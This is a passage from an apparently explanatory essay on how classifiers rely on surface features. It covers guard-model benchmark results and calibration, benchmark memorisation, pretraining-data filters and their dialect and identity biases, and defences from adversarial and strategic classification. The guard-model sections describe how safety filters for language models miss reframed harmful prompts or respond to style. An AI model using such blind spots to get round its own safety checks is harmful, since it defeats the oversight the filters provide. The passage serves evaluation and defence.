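| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% | 0.092 |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% | 0.076 |
| Average of six general models | 18.2% | 32.9% | 0.205 |

ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, while one of the test sets has 14. Many of the harms ShieldGemma misses are therefore ones Google didn't design it to catch. This is still a problem for an operator who assumes a safety filter covers every kind of harm.

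The comparison gives less support than BELLS to the view that general models make better filters. Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate general model, missed about 9% of harmful items and flagged 20% of harmless ones, averaged over the same six sets. The much smaller WildGuard missed slightly more harmful items but flagged fewer harmless ones. It may have done well partly because its training data overlap with one of the sets. BELLS compared small specialised systems with some of the largest general models of the time, so its result may be due as much to the models' size as to their generality.

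A filter with a high miss rate can still be the right choice. If 50 of every 1,000 messages are harmful, then at their respective error rates ShieldGemma would produce about 36 false positives and 25 misses, and WildGuard about 124 false positives and 5 misses. ShieldGemma makes fewer than half as many mistakes in total. But if a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, WildGuard's mistakes do less harm overall.

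The last column of the table shows calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are right. Calibration matters when setting a threshold based on the harm from each kind of mistake, because the rule p > F/(F + M) works only if p is a realistic probability.

All six general models were overconfident. Hu corrected much of this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds behind each verdict by a single number fitted to part of the data. For Llama-3.1-8B the number was 9, so log-odds of 4.5 (a probability of 99%) became 0.5 (62%). Across the models, scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no verdicts, because dividing log-odds by a positive number keeps them on the same side of even odds.

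A well-calibrated model can still miss many harmful items. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest calibration errors of the general models, but it missed 54% of harmful items across all seven sets. Sending doubtful cases to human reviewers also helps much less when a model makes many of its mistakes confidently. If reviewers took the half of OLMo-2-7B's verdicts with the lowest confidence, its error rate on the rest would be 24.7%, compared with 32.2% overall. For Gemma-2-9B, another general model, the same step would cut the rate from 17.3% to 8.4%.

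Hu also swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", which shouldn't affect any verdict. In four of 12 combinations of model and test set, the swap reversed the model's main type of error. In one set, for example, OLMo-2-7B went from missing 33% of harmful items to missing 9%, while its false positives rose from 5% to 31%. Some verdicts therefore reflect a preference for one answer letter rather than a judgement of harm.

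### Why a familiar benchmark flatters a filter

A filter can do well on a benchmark because it has seen the items, or others like them, in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Most models were much less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones.

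Accuracy on the two sets isn't directly comparable, because 38% of the public prompts were harmless but 7% of the new ones were. We can calculate from the paper's totals that Qwen3Guard flagged about 90% of the harmful prompts in the public set and between 29% and 36% of those in the new set, so it did get worse at catching harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy also fell, from 51.1% to 24.8%, but this was because the new set had a smaller share of harmless prompts. It flagged 21% or 22% of the harmful prompts in the public set and between 19% and 27% of those in the new set.

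Qwen3Guard may have memorised public prompts, but Young acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts used professional settings instead of openly harmful language, so they were also a different kind of test. Some may be hard to label fairly. One example in the paper is a question about what protects against social engineering, which a security officer might well want to know.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. The detector protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The paper attributes this to memorisation. BELLS suggests another explanation. Young describes JailbreakBench's harmful prompts as direct requests without any framing, and a detector that had learned only the form of attacks would miss them all, even if it had memorised nothing.

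A benchmark can also share a surface pattern with the training data without sharing any items. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) lists 18 datasets for training or testing detectors of malicious prompts, and many contain only one label. All 520 prompts in AdvBench are malicious, and all 1,000 in SoftAge are harmless. A classifier trained on both can tell them apart by style, much as the X-ray network learned to recognise the hospital. A randomly split test set contains the same clue. Leaving a whole source out of training makes that clue less useful, but the classifier can still rely on a pattern common to many sources, such as the typical form of a jailbreak. Young's public set has the same weakness, because 1,200 of its 1,300 prompts come from sources with a single label.

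### What a test set needs

A test set has to break the link between the surface feature and the label to reveal a blind spot. It needs harmful and harmless items, both with and without the feature, and a separate result for each of the four combinations. The harmless items should be about as long as the harmful ones, come from the same kind of source, and resemble what people really write. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) takes its harmless examples from real educational, journalistic, defensive and clinical uses, because minimal edits can produce sentences that no user would send.

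Each combination needs enough test items. If a filter catches all 30 harmful requests on a subject, as GPT-4 did for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in BELLS, its true miss rate could still be about 10%.

The labels must come from people who can recognise the harm. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to hide "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. A general filter may not flag such a request. Experts in finance, medicine and law labelled the paper's test set of 2,275 items, on which its guard model beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on requests and 15.3% on responses. But the training and test data both come from the dataset built for the project, so part of that lead may reflect the model's familiarity with the dataset's style.

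Some test items should also be newer than the filter or kept private, so that the filter hasn't been trained on them. Mariaccia and colleagues withhold most of BELLS for this reason, which makes their results harder to check. Hu publishes the identity of every item in Safety-Flag, so anyone can repeat the test, but a developer can also train on those items. An operator can avoid this trade-off by writing a private test set for its own service and adding to it whenever users or reviewers find a new kind of mistake.

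## Classifiers that choose the training data of language models

Developers also use classifiers to choose the text that a language model learns from. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a lot of spam, gibberish and pornography. Before training starts, a small classifier scores every page for quality or harm, and developers drop the pages on the wrong side of a threshold.

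When such a filter wrongly drops a page, the page's author doesn't find out and no user complains. Losing one page hardly matters, but if the filter keeps dropping pages on the same subject or in the same dialect, the model gets little chance to learn that subject or dialect.

### GPT-3's quality filter

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes an early filter of this kind. OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes by removing near-duplicates and keeping pages that resembled "high-quality reference corpora". The filter was a logistic regression on words and short phrases, much like the maximum entropy spam filter that Lowd and Meek attacked. It learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages.

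The labels recorded only each text's source, not its quality, so any feature typical of the reference collections raised a page's score, whether or not it made the page better. The strictness of such a filter can also have little to do with quality. *The Pile* (2021) describes an open dataset filtered by the same method, whose makers chose a setting that kept 24% of pages because that left them with the amount of text they needed.

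Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles scored higher if they came from urban areas, or from places with more expensive homes or more university graduates. Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, a school's average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

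Subject and style made more difference. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

The filter's scores also agreed poorly with other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable. On essays from the TOEFL English test, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the question a candidate had answered predicted the filter's score far better than the marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction.

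A stricter filter of this kind doesn't always produce a better model. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of text each, varying only how much the filter had discarded to produce that text. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, since strong selection favours pages that superficially resemble the reference text. In a further test, the share of book-like pages dropped sharply once the filter discarded more than about 60% of its input, and pages resembling medical abstracts began to disappear at lower discard rates.

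Gao notes that OpenAI went further and discarded about 98.7% of its data. That figure matches the reduction from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, so it probably includes duplicates as well as pages that failed the filter.

### The word list behind C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a dataset built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Its makers dropped every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list included "sex", so the filter had the same weakness as AOL's ban on "breast".

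Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus without the word list to see what was missing. The list had cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million (an 8% reduction) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages about 430, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a forbidden word.

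In a sample of 100,000 dropped pages, 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be dropped. The researchers read a small sample of these pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual.

The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in English typical of Hispanic users, but only 6.2% of those in English typical of white users. A fixed list of words was therefore enough to cause a bias like the dialect bias of toxicity classifiers. African American English accounts for only 0.07% of C4's pages, but the list was not the main reason, since the removal rates imply a share of only about 0.11% without it. Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with a model trained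 on tweets, which may be less reliable on web pages.

### How FineWeb-Edu's filter learns from a language model

Newer filters learn from ratings instead of word lists or sources. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a prominent open example. FineWeb is a collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, and FineWeb-Edu is the part of it that a classifier rated as educational.

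The researchers first asked a large language model, Llama 3 70B, to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching up to grade-school level. They instructed it to award points one at a time. A page gets its first point for some basic information on an educational topic and its third if it is coherent and introduces ideas relevant to a school curriculum. Some criteria concern style. The fourth point requires "a clear and consistent writing style", and the instructions give textbooks as an example to match.

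Running Llama on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a much smaller model to predict its ratings. They used 410,000 rated pages for training and the other 50,000 for testing. The small model converts a page into an embedding and computes a score from it, and the researchers round that score to a whole number. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

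A page needs a score of at least 3 to enter FineWeb-Edu. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), this threshold keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb, while a threshold of 2 would keep 5.4 trillion. At a threshold of 3, the small model had an F1 of 82% on the test pages. This measures how well its classifications match Llama's, so it doesn't detect mistakes that the two models share.

### The Wikipedia-style study

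Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether such a filter responds to what a page teaches or to how it is written. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia. They told Qwen to keep every fact, date, place and name, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length, so that only the style and formatting would change.

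They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and with two from Nvidia's NemoCurator software. All three use the same underlying embedding model.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that passed only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

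The last column uses the threshold of 3. The paper reports about 7% for FineWeb-Edu in its abstract and 6% in its results section. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps only about 9% of the text. At a stricter threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still let through about 1% of the rewritten pages.

One of the pages was a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea. Its score increased from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, after Qwen added a heading and replaced "I" with "the user". A blog post inviting readers to write haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79, still too low to pass. A lesson on binary code hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.15. When the researchers repeated the test on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the average score rose in every area.

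If a page's educational value depends only on its content, whenever rewriting the page changes the filter's decision, one of the two decisions is wrong. Either the filter accepted a worthless page because it looked like an encyclopedia article, or it had rejected a useful one because it didn't. The tea review is clearly the first kind of error. The study doesn't report how common each kind is.

The rewriting changed more than style. Qwen's version of the binary-code lesson ends with a new sentence recommending it to educators, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that the rewritten texts contain inaccuracies. Clearer organisation can also make a page more useful for teaching, and Llama's instructions reward it. But better organisation can't justify raising a tea review's score by more than two points, so the classifier relies on style as a surface feature.

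The fault lies partly in the ratings the classifier learned from. The researchers had three people rate each of 100 pages using the original instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a later Llama model. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because these were pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guard models

A developer can filter pages for harm before training and use a guard model afterwards. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four pretraining filters with three guard models on about 300,000 Common Crawl sentences. The sentences came from documents that had been searched for mentions of gender and regional origin. The filters were the C4 word list, the Hatebase list of slurs, and two trained classifiers, Dolma's toxicity filter and HateBERT. The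 guard models were Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Two filters that each flag a random 10% of sentences will agree on 82% of them, mostly by passing the same ones. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

so 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard reached only 0.34 and 0.30 with them. Of the filters, the C4 word list came closest to the guards, with values of 0.25 to 0.50. The other three agreed only weakly with any guard.

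Some of this disagreement arises because the systems look for different things. Each guard flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged. About two thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was built to detect. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent crime and politically sensitive subjects. Three quarters of MD-Judge's flags were for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups, which most of the filters are meant to catch.

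Some of these flags are mistakes by the guards rather than real misses. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and said they would keep 91.3% of those that a guard had flagged and 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a sentence about how warts are examined. But these percentages aren't general error rates, since Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them. And the students judged whether removing a text would do more harm than keeping it, which is a different question from whether it is toxic.

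The table shows how often four of the systems flagged sentences that mention different groups.

| Group mentioned | C4 word list | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
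| Western Europe | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |

The rates are so high because they cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. This selection also distorts the comparison between groups. The other three filters together flagged at most 8.7% of the Central American sentences, so the word list must have flagged at least 91.3% of them. A sample chosen largely by a list of sexual words may contain many sexual sentences, and the guards may have flagged those for their sexual content, not for mentioning Central America. The audit shows that several systems flag the same groups more often in this sample, but not how much of the difference is unjustified.

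### Why a crude filter can still help

Despite these faults, filtering can produce a better model on average. Penedo and colleagues trained one model on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb and another of the same size on 350 billion from FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, which has school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Training on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu gave the same MMLU score as training on about 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next best open dataset on that test.

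A simple filter can choose training data better than a more sophisticated one. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several methods, including asking a language model whether each page was helpful. The best model was trained on data chosen by a fastText classifier, which relies on words and short phrases.

Crude filters can work because a developer often has more text than it needs to train the model. Wrongly dropping a good page does little harm if thousands of similar pages remain, whereas a live filter that blocks a harmless message always affects the person who sent it. Spare text makes up for scattered mistakes, but not for a blind spot that makes the filter drop most pages of the same kind.

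The average also depends on which tests go into it. MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions, and FineWeb-Edu's filter selects text that resembles school material. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) goes further by training a classifier to find pages that resemble the benchmark questions themselves. Penedo and colleagues chose their threshold of 3 as a compromise between performance on knowledge tests and on others such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

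In their own measurements, filtering reduced the model's perplexity from 32 to 23 on scientific papers from one source (lower is better). It raised perplexity from 99 to 192 on tweets typical of white users, and from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English. The filtered model was therefore worse at informal writing in general, and worst at the dialect on which the unfiltered model already did worst. This may be acceptable in a model that answers exam questions, but it is a more serious fault in one that will read people's messages, including any guard model that a developer builds from it.

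## Limiting what an adversary can gain by changing features

Retraining repairs a spam filter only after spammers have found words that get past it. A designer can also try to predict how senders will change their messages, and choose a filter that will still work after those changes. The prediction depends on how much effort each change takes and how much it interferes with the sender's goal. A spammer can easily add "Thursday" to an advertisement, but removing the link to the shop defeats the purpose of sending it.

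### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains when it labels a message correctly and loses when it doesn't. The adversary gains when spam gets through, but loses something for every feature it changes.

The game starts with an ordinary naive Bayes filter trained on unaltered mail. For each spam message that this filter would block, the adversary finds the cheapest set of changes that would get it through, and makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth. The classifier then predicts these changes and revises its estimate of how likely a spammer is to send each message.

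To make the revision, the classifier works out what each message might have been before the adversary changed it. Let A(x) be the message that the adversary sends in place of x. The probability that a spam message arrives in the form x′ is then

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

Unaltered spam very rarely combines a cheap mortgage offer with the words "agenda" and "Thursday", so the ordinary filter passes a message that does. But if that message is the easiest disguise for a common offer, the formula assigns it the common offer's probability, and the revised filter can block it.

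Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In one version of the test, the adversary could add up to 20 words to a message, and in another it could replace up to 20 words with synonyms. They counted blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| Filter | What the adversary does | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
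|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Revised | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Revised | Swaps in synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Added words defeated the ordinary filter completely, and the revision undid all of the damage. It undid much of the damage from synonyms too.

These results depend on the adversary always making its best move. The revised filter is designed for spammers who disguise every message worth disguising, so it classifies the undisguised versions as legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues point out that this reduces false positives, because legitimate messages that look like plain spam now get through. But the same formula would also let through spam from a sender who added no words.

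The model also assumes that each player knows exactly what the other stands to gain or lose. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, call this unrealistic in security. In their version, the classifier assigns probabilities to the attacks the adversary might choose, instead of predicting one attack with certainty. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, let both players choose their strategies at random, so the attacker can't know exactly which filter it faces. On spam and malware, they report a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers achieved, even against attacks they hadn't designed for.

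Analyzing a single round leaves out the spammer's next move. Dalvi and colleagues concentrated on one round partly because finding an equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy, is generally intractable. When they simulated repeated rounds with added words, the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. The best innocent words appeared in so much spam that they stopped looking innocent. The adversary then dropped them, and they looked innocent again. The revised filter beat naive Bayes in every round, but the simulated adversary always assumed it was facing naive Bayes.

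### Raising the threshold

People who want a favourable decision also respond to the rule that decides it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that knows children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy enough books to fill an attic and leave them unread.

In strategic classification, the designer first publishes a rule f, where f(x) is 1 if the rule accepts a person with features x and 0 if it rejects them. (Hardt and colleagues use −1 for rejection, which changes only the units.) Changing features from x to x′ costs c(x, x′), and each person chooses the x′ that maximises

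f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Acceptance is worth 1, so a rejected person changes features only if doing so costs less than 1. The designer wants the verdict to be right for each person's original features.

Suppose a school scores applicants from 1 to 10, and those with an original score of 6 or more are qualified. A coaching company sells extra points, which add nothing to ability, for 0.8 each. Acceptance is worth more than 0.8 but less than 1.6, so applicants will buy one point but not two. If the threshold is 6, unqualified applicants with a score of 5 buy a point and get in. Raising the threshold to 7 keeps them out, because they would need two points.

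| Original score | Qualified? | Threshold 6 | Threshold 7, everyone buys if it pays | Threshold 7, qualified applicants don't buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | Accepted after paying 0.8 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 6 | Yes | Accepted | Accepted after paying 0.8 | Rejected |
| 7 or more | Yes | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The higher threshold classifies everyone correctly only if qualified applicants with a score of 6 also buy a point. The school rejects those who refuse, or who don't know that others are buying. Most honest email senders likewise don't know how the filter scores their messages, so if the operator makes it stricter to compensate for words that spammers add, it will block some of their messages too.

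Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, a designer can come as close as desired to the best possible accuracy with a threshold of this kind. In the simplest case, each set of features has a cost, and the cost of changing features is the new set's cost minus the old one's. People can move between sets with the same cost for free, so no rule can separate people who differ only in this way. The designer may as well accept everyone whose features cost more than a certain amount. A surface feature that is free to change therefore contributes nothing to the rule, however well it predicted the target in the training data.

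For general cost functions, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also describes the global optimum as intractable and defines a local optimum.

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site. They roughly rated how much changing each of 15 features would hurt a spammer. They rated removing a web address or phone number as ten times as harmful as adding words, because the spammer would lose customers. They then simulated spammers who respond to the published rule. Their classifier was more accurate than a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming, even when the spammers made only small changes and the assumed ratings were partly wrong. But the researchers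 call their ratings "rather arbitrary", and no real spammers responded to the rule.

### Who pays for the higher threshold

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measured what this defence costs people who deserve acceptance. They define the social burden of a rule as the average, over all qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could get accepted:

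B = E[min c(x, x′) over all accepted x′ | qualified].

If the school has 100 applicants at each score, the burden at a threshold of 6 is zero. At a threshold of 7, 100 of the 500 qualified applicants each need to pay 0.8, so the burden is 0.16.

Milli and colleagues consider cases in which features that make a person more likely to be qualified are always harder to acquire. They prove that if a threshold is more accurate than the ordinary one after people respond, it also increases the social burden. The institution can compromise by choosing a threshold between the ordinary one and the one that is most accurate after gaming. A disaster-relief agency, for example, should do this because it can't afford to lose much money to people who game its rule, and people in real need may find it very hard to change their features.

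The burden may also fall unevenly. Suppose a second group of applicants has the same range of ability but has to pay 1.2 for a point, which is more than acceptance is worth. Nobody in this group would have bought a point even at the old threshold. The higher threshold still shuts out its qualified members with a score of 6, so the school is rejecting them to stop gaming by people who can buy points more cheaply.

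Groups can differ in their original scores as well as in their costs. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Assuming that each extra point costs everyone the same amount, they found that raising the lending threshold widened the gap in burden between creditworthy black and white borrowers.

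### Features that cause the target

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, point out that some of the effort people put into changing their features to get a better verdict is self-improvement rather than gaming, and that the rule affects which kind of effort they choose.

Suppose an hour of study raises a pupil's exam mark by 2 points and homework mark by 1, while an hour of copying raises only the homework mark, by 3. If the teacher gives the exam a weight of e and the homework a weight of h, an hour of study adds 2e + h to the overall grade and an hour of copying adds 3h, so studying raises the grade more whenever e is greater than h. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any reasonable rule can encourage a chosen kind of effort, a simple linear rule can too.

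*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes Harris and colleagues' extension to several rounds. Because real improvements last from one round to the next and the effects of gaming don't, the decision-maker can encourage a wider range of desirable behaviour.

To choose the weights, a designer has to know which features cause the target and which only signal it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) gives the example of an employer who rewards punctuality to raise productivity. Records showing that punctual employees produce more wouldn't show that this works, since conscientious people may be both punctual and productive. The paper proves that successfully encouraging improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that this requires assumptions about the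 causal structure.

The same distinction determines whether a change to a spam message counts as gaming. Removing a link to malware makes the message harmless, so the filter is right to pass it, but adding the word "Thursday" leaves the message as harmful as before. A filter would be much harder to game if it used only features that cause harm, but a single word rarely does. The designer of a word-based filter can still limit how much any one word, or any added word, can change the score.

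### Spreading the weights evenly

Suppose a filter has 11 innocent words whose weights sum to −3.0, and a spam message scores 1.5 above the threshold. If one word has a weight of −2.0 and the other ten have −0.1 each, a spammer needs to add only that one word. If all 11 have the same weight, about −0.27, the spammer must add six. Lowd and Meek's comparison of naive Bayes with maximum entropy fits this pattern.

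Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe a training method by Kołcz and Teo (2009) that keeps the weights as even as possible to limit what an adversary can gain by changing features. They add that Grosse and colleagues (2016) tried a similar approach on malware, using only features of nearly equal importance, and found it ineffective.

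Spreading weight evenly across features forces an attacker to make more changes, but it doesn't make each change harder. This helps if every change is difficult. It does little against spammers who add words automatically, because a program can add six words as easily as one.

### Non-negative weights

Fleshman and colleagues go further and forbid negative weights altogether, so that added words can't help a spammer at all. Their filter flags a message if

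b + Σ wᵢxᵢ ≥ 0, with every wᵢ ≥ 0,

where xᵢ is 1 if the message contains word i and 0 if it doesn't. Adding words changes some of the xᵢ from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone, so the score changes by the sum of the added words' weights. None of those weights is negative, so the score can't fall, and the filter still flags every message that it flagged before. The constant b must be negative, because otherwise the filter would flag everything, even an empty message.

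The only change to training is that the program sets any negative weight to zero after each update. Words typical of legitimate mail end up with no weight, so adding them to a message cannot lower its spam score. A neural network has the same guarantee if all its layers have non-negative weights and no unit's output falls when its input rises.

The researchers tested the method on two public email collections and two malware detectors. One detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and the other is a logistic regression on six-byte sequences. The attacker knew each model completely but could only add material.

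| Test | Accuracy without attack, ordinary model | Accuracy without attack, non-negative model | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary model | Attacks that succeeded, non-negative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 2006 | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100%, with 7 added words | None |
| Spam, 2007 | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100%, with 4 added words | None |
| Malware, MalConv | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Malware, byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100%, with 41 added sequences | None |

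Attacks on the non-negative MalConv succeeded only on small files, though in theory none should have. The detector pads small files to a fixed length with a filler value, which it had learned to count as weak evidence of malware. The added material replaced some of this filler, so the attacker was removing a feature as well as adding others, and the guarantee doesn't cover removal.

Other defences did worse against added features. Fleshman and colleagues cite a spam filter by Jorgensen and colleagues (2008) that had 77.2% precision and 74.3% recall under attack on the 2006 mail. The non-negative filter had 91.2% precision and 82.0% recall. They also cite an Android malware detector that was designed to limit an attacker's success, but its detection rate still fell from 95% to 60%.

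In the malware tests, the lost accuracy came mostly from missed malware. Precision hardly changed, but MalConv's recall fell from 97.2% to 88.8%. In the spam tests, the loss also affected honest senders. If the test mail had the same share of spam as each whole collection, the reported precision and recall imply that the share of legitimate mail flagged as spam rose from about 5% to 15% in the 2006 test, and from 0.2% to about 7% in the 2007 test.

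For example, in the earlier naive Bayes filter, the threshold is 1.0, "mortgage" adds 1.5, and "agenda" and "Thursday" each subtract 1.0. A colleague's message with Thursday's agenda, including an item on mortgage rates, scores −0.5 and passes. If the designer sets the two negative weights to zero, spammers can no longer exploit them, but the colleague's message now scores 1.5 and the filter blocks it. Raising the threshold to 2.0 would let the message through, along with spam that mentions a mortgage without calling it cheap. Retraining would adjust the other weights, but innocent words still couldn't count in a message's favour, so the filter loses much of its advantage over a plain list of forbidden words.

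The designer can avoid some of this loss. Fleshman and colleagues suggest using an ordinary model most of the time and switching to the non-negative one when there are signs of an attack. From the derivation, it also seems that only features an attacker can add need non-negative weights. A filter could still subtract points when the sender is in the recipient's address book, because a spammer can't change that by adding words.

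Spammers can also remove or rewrite suspicious words, and non-negative weights don't prevent this. Fleshman and colleagues argue that forcing attackers to do this more difficult work is valuable in itself. This argument has become weaker for spam, because spammers can now easily rewrite a message with a language model.

### Using only features that can't change

A designer could go further and drop every feature that an adversary can change. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) compared this with other approaches to telling Twitter bots from people. They specified which account features a bot could change and how those features depend on one another. For example, an inactive account can't have posted any tweets.

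They then chose a model in four ways and measured each model's area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| How the researchers chose the model | AUC | Verdicts open to gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, ignoring gaming | 0.763 | 60.0% |
| Best model using only unchangeable features | 0.570 | 0% |
| Best model that passed a simplified test for gaming | 0.754 | 57.1% |
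| Best model that passed the full test for gaming | 0.727 | 9.9% |

Using only unchangeable features prevented gaming, but left the classifier only a little better than guessing. The researchers' method, the full test, samples changes that a bot could make to an account and checks how often they produce the verdict the bot wants. Of 901 models trained in the ordinary way with different settings, 76 passed, and the researchers picked the best of these. This kept most of the accuracy and reduced the share of verdicts open to gaming by a factor of six. Because the method selects from existing models instead of training a new one, it works only if one of them is already both accurate and hard to game.

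The simplified test shows what can go wrong when a designer misjudges which changes are possible. It used a mathematical approximation of the real set of possible changes. Under that approximation, none of the chosen model's verdicts could be gamed, but in reality 57.1% could.

The full test also depends on its assumptions. Cheon and colleagues treated an account's number of followers as unchangeable, although Milli and colleagues note that wealthy people can buy followers. If bots can too, they may be able to game even the model that uses only "unchangeable" features. The test also samples changes at random and uses a limit of 5%, so a verdict can pass even if a few of the possible changes would reverse it. If 4% would, a bot that tried changes at random would need about 25 attempts on average to find one that works.

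## Training on examples that break the surface pattern

Forbidding negative weights, or dropping every feature that a sender can change, makes a classifier less accurate because it loses useful evidence. Another approach keeps all the features and changes the training examples, so that a surface feature no longer predicts the label and the classifier has to learn something else.

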